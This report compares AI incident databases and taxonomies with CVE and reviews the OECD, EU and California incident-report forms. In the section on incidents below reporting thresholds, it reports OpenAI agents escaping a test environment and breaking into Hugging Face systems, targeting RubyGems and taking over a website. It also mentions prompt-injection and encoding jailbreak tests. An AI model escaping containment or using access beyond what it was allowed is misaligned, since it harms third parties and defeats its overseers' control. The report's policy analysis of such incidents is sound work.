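The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly helped to harm, or nearly harm, people, property or the environment. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A near harm counts if something outside the system prevented the damage. The database would therefore include a robot that moved dangerously until a nearby worker cut the power, but usually not one that detected its own fault and shut down.

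An event can count as an incident in the AIID even if the system worked as designed, as when someone uses a deepfake in a scam. Editors normally leave out errors that occur only in testing, vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited, and poor service that only inconveniences users. Grok's antisemitic posts would probably qualify, while Anthropic's server bugs and OpenAI's goblins probably would not. The AIID thus tends to exclude some of the failures whose causes developers have explained best.

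Editors file a hazard that has not yet caused harm as an "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that two years after the public launch, a backlog of issues had built up in the review queue.

Anyone can submit a source, such as a news article or a court filing, to the AI Incident Database, where it becomes a report. An editor then searches for the event it describes and either attaches the report to an existing incident or creates a new incident with its own number. For example, a local article about a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator's notice about the same event are two reports of one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counted over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. *Automating AI Failure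 Tracking* (2025) proposes software to suggest likely matches to the editors.

The AIID counts events, while CVE counts flaws that a supplier could fix separately. If one fault in a driver-assistance system caused twenty crashes, CVE might have a single record and the AIID twenty incidents. Editors can mark a repeated event as a variant if it involves the same system and has similar causes and harms, but this requires knowing something about the causes. Paeth and colleagues write that reports of such crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart.

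Editors also write a title and a short description for each incident, and fill in four fields for who built the system, who deployed it, who suffered harm, and which systems played a part. They pair specific names with broader classes, such as ChatGPT with "large language models", so that users can find similar incidents. None of the four fields records a technical cause, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to read an incident's title as a finding about its cause. Researchers label causes by applying separate taxonomies to the same incidents.

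### Known and potential causes

The taxonomy that deals with technical causes is called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for incidents whose exact causes outsiders seldom know. It has three linked sets of labels:

- **Goals** describe what the system was for, such as face recognition.
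- **Methods** describe how its developer built it, for example with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.
- **Failures** give technical reasons for the harm, such as concept drift, in which the world changes after training and the model's learned patterns no longer hold.

In the AI Incident Database's *GMF*, annotators mark each label as known or potential. A known technical failure "almost certainly contributes" to what went wrong, and a potential one "probably contributes". Annotators also attach the passages that support a label and can explain their reasoning in a comment. Readers who distrust the potential labels can count only the known ones.

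Pittaras and McGregor use incident 72 as their example. Facebook's software translated "good morning" as "attack them", which led to an arrest. Their procedure has six steps:

1. The annotator chooses the goal, Translation, which is clear from the reports.
2. The annotator retrieves earlier incidents with the same goal.
3. Experts contribute what they know about how translation systems work and where they tend to fail.
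4. The annotator combines all this to choose the methods that Facebook probably used.
5. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents that involved those methods.
6. With the causes given for those incidents and the experts' knowledge, the annotator chooses likely causes for this one.

An annotator might mark "limited dataset" as a potential failure because the model may have seen too few examples of the greeting. But a coding error that made the software misidentify the language could produce the same mistranslation. The annotator can't tell from an article about the arrest which explanation is right. Facebook would have to examine the system to find out.

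The procedure also lets annotators treat earlier guesses as evidence for later ones. If annotators have attributed three translation failures to limited data, the next annotator has a reason to do the same. The total then rises to four, although nobody has examined a dataset. Annotators can upgrade a label from potential to known, or withdraw it, only with new evidence.

Pittaras and McGregor's team of PhD-level AI researchers and engineers first labelled 41 incidents, giving each an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes. They marked 51% of all labels as potential. The goal is nearly always known, so the potential labels must be mostly methods and causes. If every goal was known, about 61% of the method and cause labels were potential.

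The most common known failure on the GMF page is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents. It means a system performs badly on cases unlike its training examples, which could describe many learned errors. "Lack of transparency" (42) and "misinformation generation hazard" (36) are also near the top, but they describe what an outsider can observe more than a mistake made in building the system. The most common potential failure is "limited dataset" (26), and confirming it usually requires the training data.

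News coverage can also affect which causes seem common. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) applies a different failure taxonomy to 499 public incidents and attributes most of them to how people used the systems. That may be correct, especially as the AIID includes deliberate misuse, but journalists can also find out what a user did much more easily than how a developer trained the model.

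### How many incidents have labels, and whether annotators agree

By August 2024, annotators had applied GMF to 188 of the AIID's 750-plus incidents, or at most 25%. The current GMF page gives totals for each label but not the number of incidents labelled. The AIID has since grown to about 1,600 incidents. If annotators have labelled no more since then, the share is now about 12%.

A second taxonomy, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers harm. It separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as a violation of someone's rights. Under CSET's definition, harm requires someone or something that experienced it, a harmful event or issue, and a direct link to an AI system's behaviour. The taxonomy helps establish who or what was harmed and how, but mostly not why the system failed.

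Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET labels in August 2024. CSET says it annotated nearly 300 between June 2022 and June 2024, when it stopped. Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of the incidents now in the database.

CSET had two people classify each incident independently, followed by peer review and random quality checks. According to Paeth and colleagues, better definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not eliminate them, partly because they had different cultural and personal experiences. Paeth and colleagues report neither percentage agreement nor kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The AI Incident Database publishes one annotator's labels separately as *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, so a researcher who also had the second annotator's labels could calculate both.

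Pittaras and McGregor suggest requiring a minimum level of agreement on GMF labels before researchers rely on them, but they report no agreement figure for the first 41 incidents. A blind test with two experts, like the one CWE still needs, could measure agreement on known and potential causes separately. Low agreement on known causes would be more serious, because those are the labels readers are meant to trust.

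### AVID, the closest copy of CVE

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit, runs the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which has two kinds of record. A vulnerability describes a recurring failure and has an identifier much like a CVE ID, while a report documents one example of a failure. For example, AVID-2022-V001 describes gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased, and separate reports measure that bias with different tests. An AVID vulnerability doesn't have to be a security flaw, so AVID can cover failures learned in training that a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) would reject.

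Each record has fields for a description, the developer and deployer, the affected dataset, model or system, references, taxonomy labels, and credit for whoever found the problem. AVID's *Base Classes* grades reports by how much quantitative evidence they contain:

| Report type | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Issue | A qualitative assessment of one or a few examples |
| Advisory | A qualitative assessment of several incidents |
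| Measurement | A test result with data and a metric |
| Detection | A measurement that a threshold or statistical test shows to be critical |

AVID's *Taxonomy Library* describes classifying records by effect (security, ethics or performance) and by stage of development, from "business understanding" to "deployment". Neither classification identifies the underlying mistake, as a CWE class is meant to. AVID also lets organisations apply their own taxonomies to the same records. This suits teams with different needs, but two organisations could not combine their totals unless they had used the same taxonomy.

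*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 AVID vulnerabilities, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. One of them, AVID-2022-V004, is the Facebook mistranslation that led to an arrest, which the other database lists as an incident rather than a vulnerability.

AVID, the project that copied CVE most closely, has since stopped adding vulnerabilities, the part of its database that most resembled CVE. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, so for now AVID will file every new submission as a report. Majumdar also narrowed the database to general-purpose AI, such as chatbots, agents and the tools for building them.

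The number of reports, by contrast, has grown. AVID's *Database* lists eight from 2022 and 2023 combined, while the numbering for 2026 reaches 709. Majumdar promised a new release every week or two. The latest report listed is dated 17 March 2026, so AVID was active at least until then.

Many of the new reports come from automated tests, and each test of each model gets its own report number. Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 has 15 reports for one family of tests, which differ in how they encode text, for example in Morse code or Braille. A developer might consider all 15 a single weakness. Other reports duplicate CVE records. CVE-2024-10954, a prompt injection flaw in the program GPT Academic, is also listed as AVID-2026-R0018, so anyone who combined the two databases would have to remove the duplicates.

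Still, these tests allow a comparison that CVE and the AIID do not. Contributors ran the same 15 encoding tests on Kimi and Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct, so a reader can compare their scores. Comparing the number of reports would be a mistake, because a report can contain a measurement that shows no failure, and a developer whose models nobody tested has no reports.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

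The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies every incident it takes from the AIID. The tracker's *How is AI harming us?* puts the total at 1,600. A language model reads the reports and labels each incident under five taxonomies: severity of harm, risk level under the EU's AI Act, general type of risk, specific type of risk, and cause.

The tracker's causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and at what stage it arose, but not the technical cause. Two chatbots that gave dangerous advice after release could therefore get identical labels even if one failed because of a coding error and the other because of behavior learned in training.

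In its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the MIT AI Incident Tracker team tested the labels on ten incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the incidents from the AIID's reports. For the two taxonomies with ordered levels, the team measured agreement with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa was 0.31 for severity, which covered ten types of harm per incident, and 0.56 for the EU risk level. The reviewers then settled their differences, and the team compared eight models against the agreed labels.

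Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 agreed with the reviewers at least as much as the reviewers agreed with each other on severity, general type of risk and cause. The EU risk level was hard for all the models, and four agreed with the reviewers on it less often than chance would predict. After the team clarified the instructions, Opus 4.6 reached the human level of agreement on all five taxonomies. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same label in 94% of repeated runs on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5.

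These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. For three of the taxonomies, a single incident changes the score by ten percentage points, and the team had refined the instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the final comparison. It plans a larger study with some incidents held back.

The human baseline is also lower than it looks, because it measures how often reviewers agree with each other, while the model is compared with their final labels. If two reviewers agree on six incidents out of ten and settle the other four by adopting each person's label twice, each reviewer matches the final labels on eight. A model that matched only six would reach the "human" level of agreement but score lower than either reviewer.

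The MIT AI Incident Tracker reports that the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. That share could have fallen without reliability failures becoming any rarer, because incidents involving generated video, voice or images rose sharply over the same period and now make up around half the total.

### Comparison with the National Vulnerability Database

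| | NVD | AIID with GMF | AVID | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Vulnerabilities | Harmful events | Reported failures and test results | The AIID's events |
| Who adds labels | NIST's analysts, suppliers and CISA | Expert annotators | Contributors, partly with software | A language model |
| Size | 48,171 new records in 2025 | Over 750 incidents in August 2024 | 40 vulnerabilities and over 700 reports | 1,600 incidents |
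| Gaps in labelling | More than 27,000 records awaiting NIST's analysis at the end of 2025 | About three-quarters of incidents without GMF labels | No new vulnerabilities | Every incident labelled, but not by technical cause |
| Main evidence | Suppliers' records, advisories and fixes | News and other public documents | Tests and existing CVE records | The AIID's reports |

The AIID has far fewer people than the NVD, but also far fewer records. McGregor credits one person, Daniel Atherton, as the AIID's editing team, along with a wider community of contributors. At their 2025 pace, NIST's analysts would process 1,600 records in about two weeks.

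More annotators could label the whole AIID, but many causes would remain potential rather than known, because an annotator may have only a journalist's account of the harm. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) likewise finds that incident databases depend on the media and voluntary submissions and lack reliable ways to get technical information. By contrast, an NVD analyst usually starts with a supplier's description and can often consult the fix.

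For example, when an OpenAI update made its model flatter users, an annotator might have guessed from users' screenshots that a training reward was responsible, but could not have known about the thumbs-up reward until OpenAI described it. Even then, "potential" would have been the right label, because OpenAI had not isolated the reward's effect.

A vulnerability that NIST never analyses may still have a CWE class from its supplier, but an AIID incident without a GMF label usually has no classification from its developer.

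Coverage is also uneven. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news to be overrepresented, and harm inside private organisations to be underrepresented. They advise against using incident counts to compare safety without a measure of how much people use each system. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which are becoming safer per mile while more of them are on the road, so the number of incidents could rise even as the technology improves.

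Evidence from developers would help, but not in every case. Paeth and colleagues note that a developer may not have kept adequate logs, and that customers may have changed the system or connected it to other systems. Even a legal duty to report would leave some causes unknown.

Developers also have a reason not to disclose failures. McGregor told a workshop at NIST in May 2026 that companies need records of accidents and malfunctions to improve their products, but that product liability makes such records politically difficult. Security flaws are commercially simpler, because companies already work together on them. He suggested that governments have a reason to collect records of AI failures, since they use so many AI systems.

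## Report forms written for AI failures

Developers know more about the causes of their failures than incident databases can record from news reports, and governments have begun to design forms that could collect this information. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common form in 2025. The EU has a form for the most capable general-purpose models and has drafted another for AI in sensitive fields such as hiring. California has a form for reports under a law known as SB 53. None of the four has a field for a CWE class or uses any other fixed list of technical causes.

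### The fields on each form

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out the OECD's form, which anyone may use to report an incident. They collected 88 possible fields from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database, and kept 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, details of the person reporting, severity, type of harm, and how the AI system was related to the incident.

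The last of these fields comes closest to recording a cause. The reporter ticks one or more options. Three apply when the system directly caused the incident, contributed to it, or failed to act when it should have. The others cover misuse of the system or too much trust in it, human error, a system that breaks the law, and anything else. The options mostly describe the system's part in the event. In Perset and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car that misreads a road signal and crashes is a direct cause, while a data scientist who trains a model on flawed data has made a human error. Both options would apply if the car misread the signal because its model was trained on flawed data, but a witness to the crash could only tick direct cause. In optional boxes, the reporter can link the incident to the training data or the model and add a short explanation.

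The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance, sets out what the reports should include. The Commission published a matching form on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

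*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, summarises the nine items the code lists. Seven belong in the first report, including the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model involved. The root cause analysis can come later, with the final report due within 60 days of resolving the incident. That analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, "including the inputs used" and any safeguards that failed. Training could count as a factor, but the code does not mention it. A developer might therefore describe the prompt and the failed filter without investigating why the model responded as it did.

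Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, would use a separate form, the European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). They choose from eight types of incident, seven of which are harms or breaches of rights. In the final report, they explain the root cause in their own words. A provider that later decides an incident was not reportable must give its reasons.

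When the Commission released this draft, the rules were due to apply from August 2026, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Pinsent Masons says incident reporting is among the delayed duties.

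California's form is the shortest. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a "critical safety incident", a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53*. Members of the public can report through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

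| | OECD framework | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems (draft) | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | Voluntary | In force | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | In force |
| Who reports | Anyone | Developers of models with systemic risk | Mainly providers | Developers of frontier models; the public may also report |
| Trigger | Harm, or an event that could plausibly lead to it | A serious incident | A serious incident | A critical safety incident |
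| Is a cause required? | Only the system's link to the incident | Yes, by the final report | Yes, in the final report | No |
| Fixed list or free text for the cause | List for the link; optional short text on data and model | Written analysis | Free text | Neither |
| What outsiders can see | The OECD plans to feed reports into its public incident monitor | The Commission has confirmed filings without releasing them | The form goes to an authority and has no public section | Annual anonymised reports, due to begin by 1 January 2027 |

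New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Someone with every report filed on the two EU forms could count deaths or breaches of rights, but would have to read and classify each explanation to count causes. The OECD's list would allow a count of direct causes and human errors, but its categories are too coarse to separate a bad training reward from a bug.

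### Failures that happen without an attacker

All four forms can accept failures that would not qualify for a CVE identifier, because the forms don't require anyone to have exploited anything. The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to certain harms. If a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong appeal deadline and the tenant loses their home as a result, that could count as an incident.

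There is a good case for indexing the underlying flaw as well as the harmful event. A flaw here means an undesirable behaviour or property of an AI system that other people can reproduce, whether or not it has hurt anyone. This definition is broader than that of a vulnerability, and it suits failures a model learns in training, for reasons mostly unrelated to security.

Many AI failures occur only some of the time. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000, a tester who tries 100 conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). A company handling 10 million such conversations a day would produce about 10,000 dangerous answers daily. A useful report would give the number of attempts and the number of failures. None of the four forms has a field for this, though the OECD's has an optional field for steps to reproduce the incident, and the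 EU's code includes patterns that a developer has detected, such as aggregate data on near misses.

The same flaw can also appear in models from several developers. If one hidden instruction misleads assistants from three companies, those companies may share no code, and without shared code a single CVE identifier would be hard to justify. The OECD's form can cover several systems and organisations in one report. A flaw report could also list every model tested and its failure rate, much as AVID's encoding tests let readers compare two developers' models. The EU's code lets a developer group similar incidents, but each developer reports only on its own models.

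A wider unit is harder to count consistently. "Sometimes gives false answers" describes every language model, and a developer could report it once or a thousand times. CVE limits this problem by separating flaws that a supplier could fix independently. An index of AI flaws could instead tie each entry to a fixed set of prompts and a scoring rule, so that two developers' results would be comparable even if neither knew the cause. Developers might then train their models to pass those prompts, so the organisation running the index would have to keep some of them private and replace them regularly.

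### Incidents that fall below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU's rules covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

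*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to these incidents. Under the law's definition of a reportable incident, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (ETO AGORA, 2025), theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. An AI system can break into another company without meeting any of these conditions.

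OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

The EU's threshold is lower but less clear. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), OpenAI had filed no formal report. Euractiv suggests that it may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

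Outsiders can't be sure which incidents OpenAI reported. In another case, its agents took over a German-language website and used it as a discussion forum. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed an incident report. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) understood this to mean a report about the website. Eleven days after the spokesperson's statement, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the website incident. The spokesperson may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face. A published list of report numbers and dates would have settled the question.

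It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the reports the Commission already had did not give a complete count.

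An unclear reporting threshold makes totals misleading, because a company that interprets it broadly files more reports than one that interprets it narrowly. A second tier of reports with a lower threshold would help. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine safety-critical industries, also considers voluntary channels and near-miss reporting alongside mandatory thresholds.

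Hennis, who writes for a training company, points out that the EU's code already requires developers to consider near misses when they identify risks or reassess their safety frameworks, although the Act itself doesn't mention them. But developers keep most of this information to themselves. Voluntary reports would reveal more failures but wouldn't make totals comparable, because the most candid company would again have the longest list.

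### Confidential reports and legal risk

Developers have good reasons to keep reports private. A detailed account of how an agent escaped its test environment could help someone repeat the attack, and a root cause analysis may contain trade secrets or users' conversations. California accepts reports in confidence, and its first public summary is due by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*.

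That summary will be anonymised. If the state removes developers' names, readers won't be able to use it to compare developers, however well it classifies the incidents. There are so few frontier developers that readers might still guess who was responsible from the details, which gives officials a reason to remove those too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law matter for AI governance elsewhere, and other governments may copy the summary's design.

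Regulators could publish a few coded fields and keep the narrative private. A public entry might list the developer, the month, the type of behaviour, the type of cause and how the developer tested it. This would reveal little to an attacker, although being named would still embarrass the developer. The forms would first need codes for behaviour and cause, because officials can't safely publish free text without reading and editing it.

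Companies also worry that a report will become evidence against them. The EU's code states that reporting is "not an admission of wrongdoing", and the draft high-risk form similarly states that submitting it does not amount to a conclusion that the system failed or contributed to the incident. act legal cautions that this principle has yet to be proven in practice. The facts in a report might also help a regulator or a claimant even if the company has admitted no fault.

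A company that stays silent also risks a fine. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, and California's penalties reach $1 million per violation. These penalties matter most for incidents that outsiders are likely to discover, since a company may reasonably think nobody will find out about a failure visible only in its internal logs. Stronger legal protection for the contents of a report would give companies more reason to be candid about such failures, but could also make it harder for injured people to prove their case.

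### The temptation to choose a mild label

A fixed list would make reports easier to count but would also let developers choose the option least damaging to themselves. On the OECD's form, a developer could tick "human error" and blame the user, while the user could tick "direct cause" for the same failure. The severity options, which run from hazard to disaster, are just as open to judgement.

The label given to a failure can also change the deadline for reporting it. Under the EU's code, a developer has 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach but 15 days to report serious harm to property. If an agent breaks into another company's servers and deletes its data, both descriptions fit, and the second would give the developer ten more days.

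Free text doesn't remove this incentive. A developer can write that "unusual user inputs" caused a failure as easily as it can tick a box, and a vague paragraph is harder to challenge than a definite label. With a list, someone else can at least classify the same incident and compare their label with the developer's.

The OECD's form requires every reporter to state their relationship to the incident, for example that they work for the developer, use the system or were affected by it. This would make it easy to see whether developers choose "human error" more often than other people do for the same incidents. The comparison works only when outsiders know about the incident, as they did with RubyGems.

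Regulators could check the rest by having reviewers classify a random sample of each developer's reports without seeing the developer's labels, much as NIST compares its CWE classes with those of suppliers. The reviewers would need evidence, not just the developer's conclusion. The EU's code helps because developers must describe the material that shows how their model was involved.

### Separate codes for the problem and the cause

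CWE labels a flaw only by the type of mistake behind it. Medical device regulators use a different design. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) maintains shared codes for reports of devices that malfunction or harm patients. Regulators in the United States, Britain and Australia use these codes, and Europe requires serious incident reports to include the codes for device problems, according to Casus Consulting's *IMDRF adverse event vigilance reporting*.

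IMDRF's *Adverse Events Terminology* lists seven annexes, each with its own terms:

- Annex A: the problem with the device
- Annex B: the type of investigation
- Annex C: what the investigation found
- Annex D: what the investigators concluded
- Annex E: the patient's signs, symptoms or conditions
- Annex F: the effect on the patient's health
- Annex G: the component involved

This separation lets a hospital report that a pump stopped without guessing why. The manufacturer can add the findings and conclusion after examining the pump. A finding also differs from a conclusion, since investigators might find a worn seal but conclude that it did not contribute to the stoppage.

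The Commission's draft form for high-risk AI appears to borrow from device reporting. It has fields for a lot number, a firmware version and the date the "manufacturer" learned that an incident was reportable. It has no codes for the problem, the findings or the conclusion.

### An invented failure recorded in this way

The following failure is invented, and the entries are not real IMDRF terms. A city's chatbot answers residents' questions about housing benefit. It tells some people who write in Polish that they have 14 days to appeal against a decision, when they have 30. One resident learns of the decision after 20 days, believes the deadline has passed and loses the benefit.

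The developer asks the chatbot 200 test questions in each language. The chatbot gives the wrong deadline 24 times in Polish (12%) and twice in English (1%). Removing lines from the system prompt makes no difference. The developer then finds an outdated Polish leaflet among the documents used to adapt the model and repeats that stage of training four times, twice with the leaflet and twice without. The versions trained with the leaflet make 22 and 26 errors in 200 Polish questions, and those trained without it make 3 and 1.

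| Annex | First report | After the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| A, problem | False statement about a legal deadline | Unchanged |
| B, type of investigation | None yet | Repeated questions; prompt lines removed; model retrained |
| C, findings | None yet | Outdated document in the training data; far fewer errors without it |
| D, conclusion | Cause not established | Outdated training data, supported by retraining |
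| E, adapted to the person's immediate situation | Did not appeal | Unchanged |
| F, adapted to the lasting effect | Lost housing benefit | Unchanged |
| G, component | Not known | The adapted language model |

The resident or an advice charity could supply the entries for A, E and F, but only the developer could supply most of the others. The error rates would need their own numerical fields, because a code such as "far fewer errors" would not distinguish 1% from 5%.

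Suppose a second city's chatbot, from another company, makes the same mistake, and that company adds a correction to the system prompt without looking for the cause. Its report would have the same entry as the first under A, but "cause not established" under D. A search for false deadlines would find both failures, and a count of causes supported by retraining would include only the first. CWE allows only one type of answer, so the second company would have to guess at a cause or leave the class blank. Either way, the two failures might never appear together in a search.

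A developer could still choose "cause not established" every time to avoid admitting a mistake. But Annex B would show whether it had investigated, and readers could count how often each developer chose that option without investigating.

Separate fields also don't guarantee that people will choose the same codes. One labeller might record the Polish answers as a false statement and another as unequal treatment of people who speak different languages. People who report device problems evidently face similar choices, since IMDRF (2026) has issued guidance with worked examples of common coding difficulties. An AI version would need a blind test of agreement for each field, which CWE lacks. Agreement might well be higher on the observed problem than on the conclusion, since people can read a wrong answer without knowing how the developer trained the model.

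The lists would also have to change as new kinds of failure appeared. IMDRF accepts proposals until 1 September each year and publishes revised terms the following March. On that schedule, a code for an AI failure first seen in October could take about 17 months to appear, while developers release new models every few months. An "other" option with a short description would let people report the failure in the meantime, and the list's maintainers could reclassify those reports once a suitable code existed.
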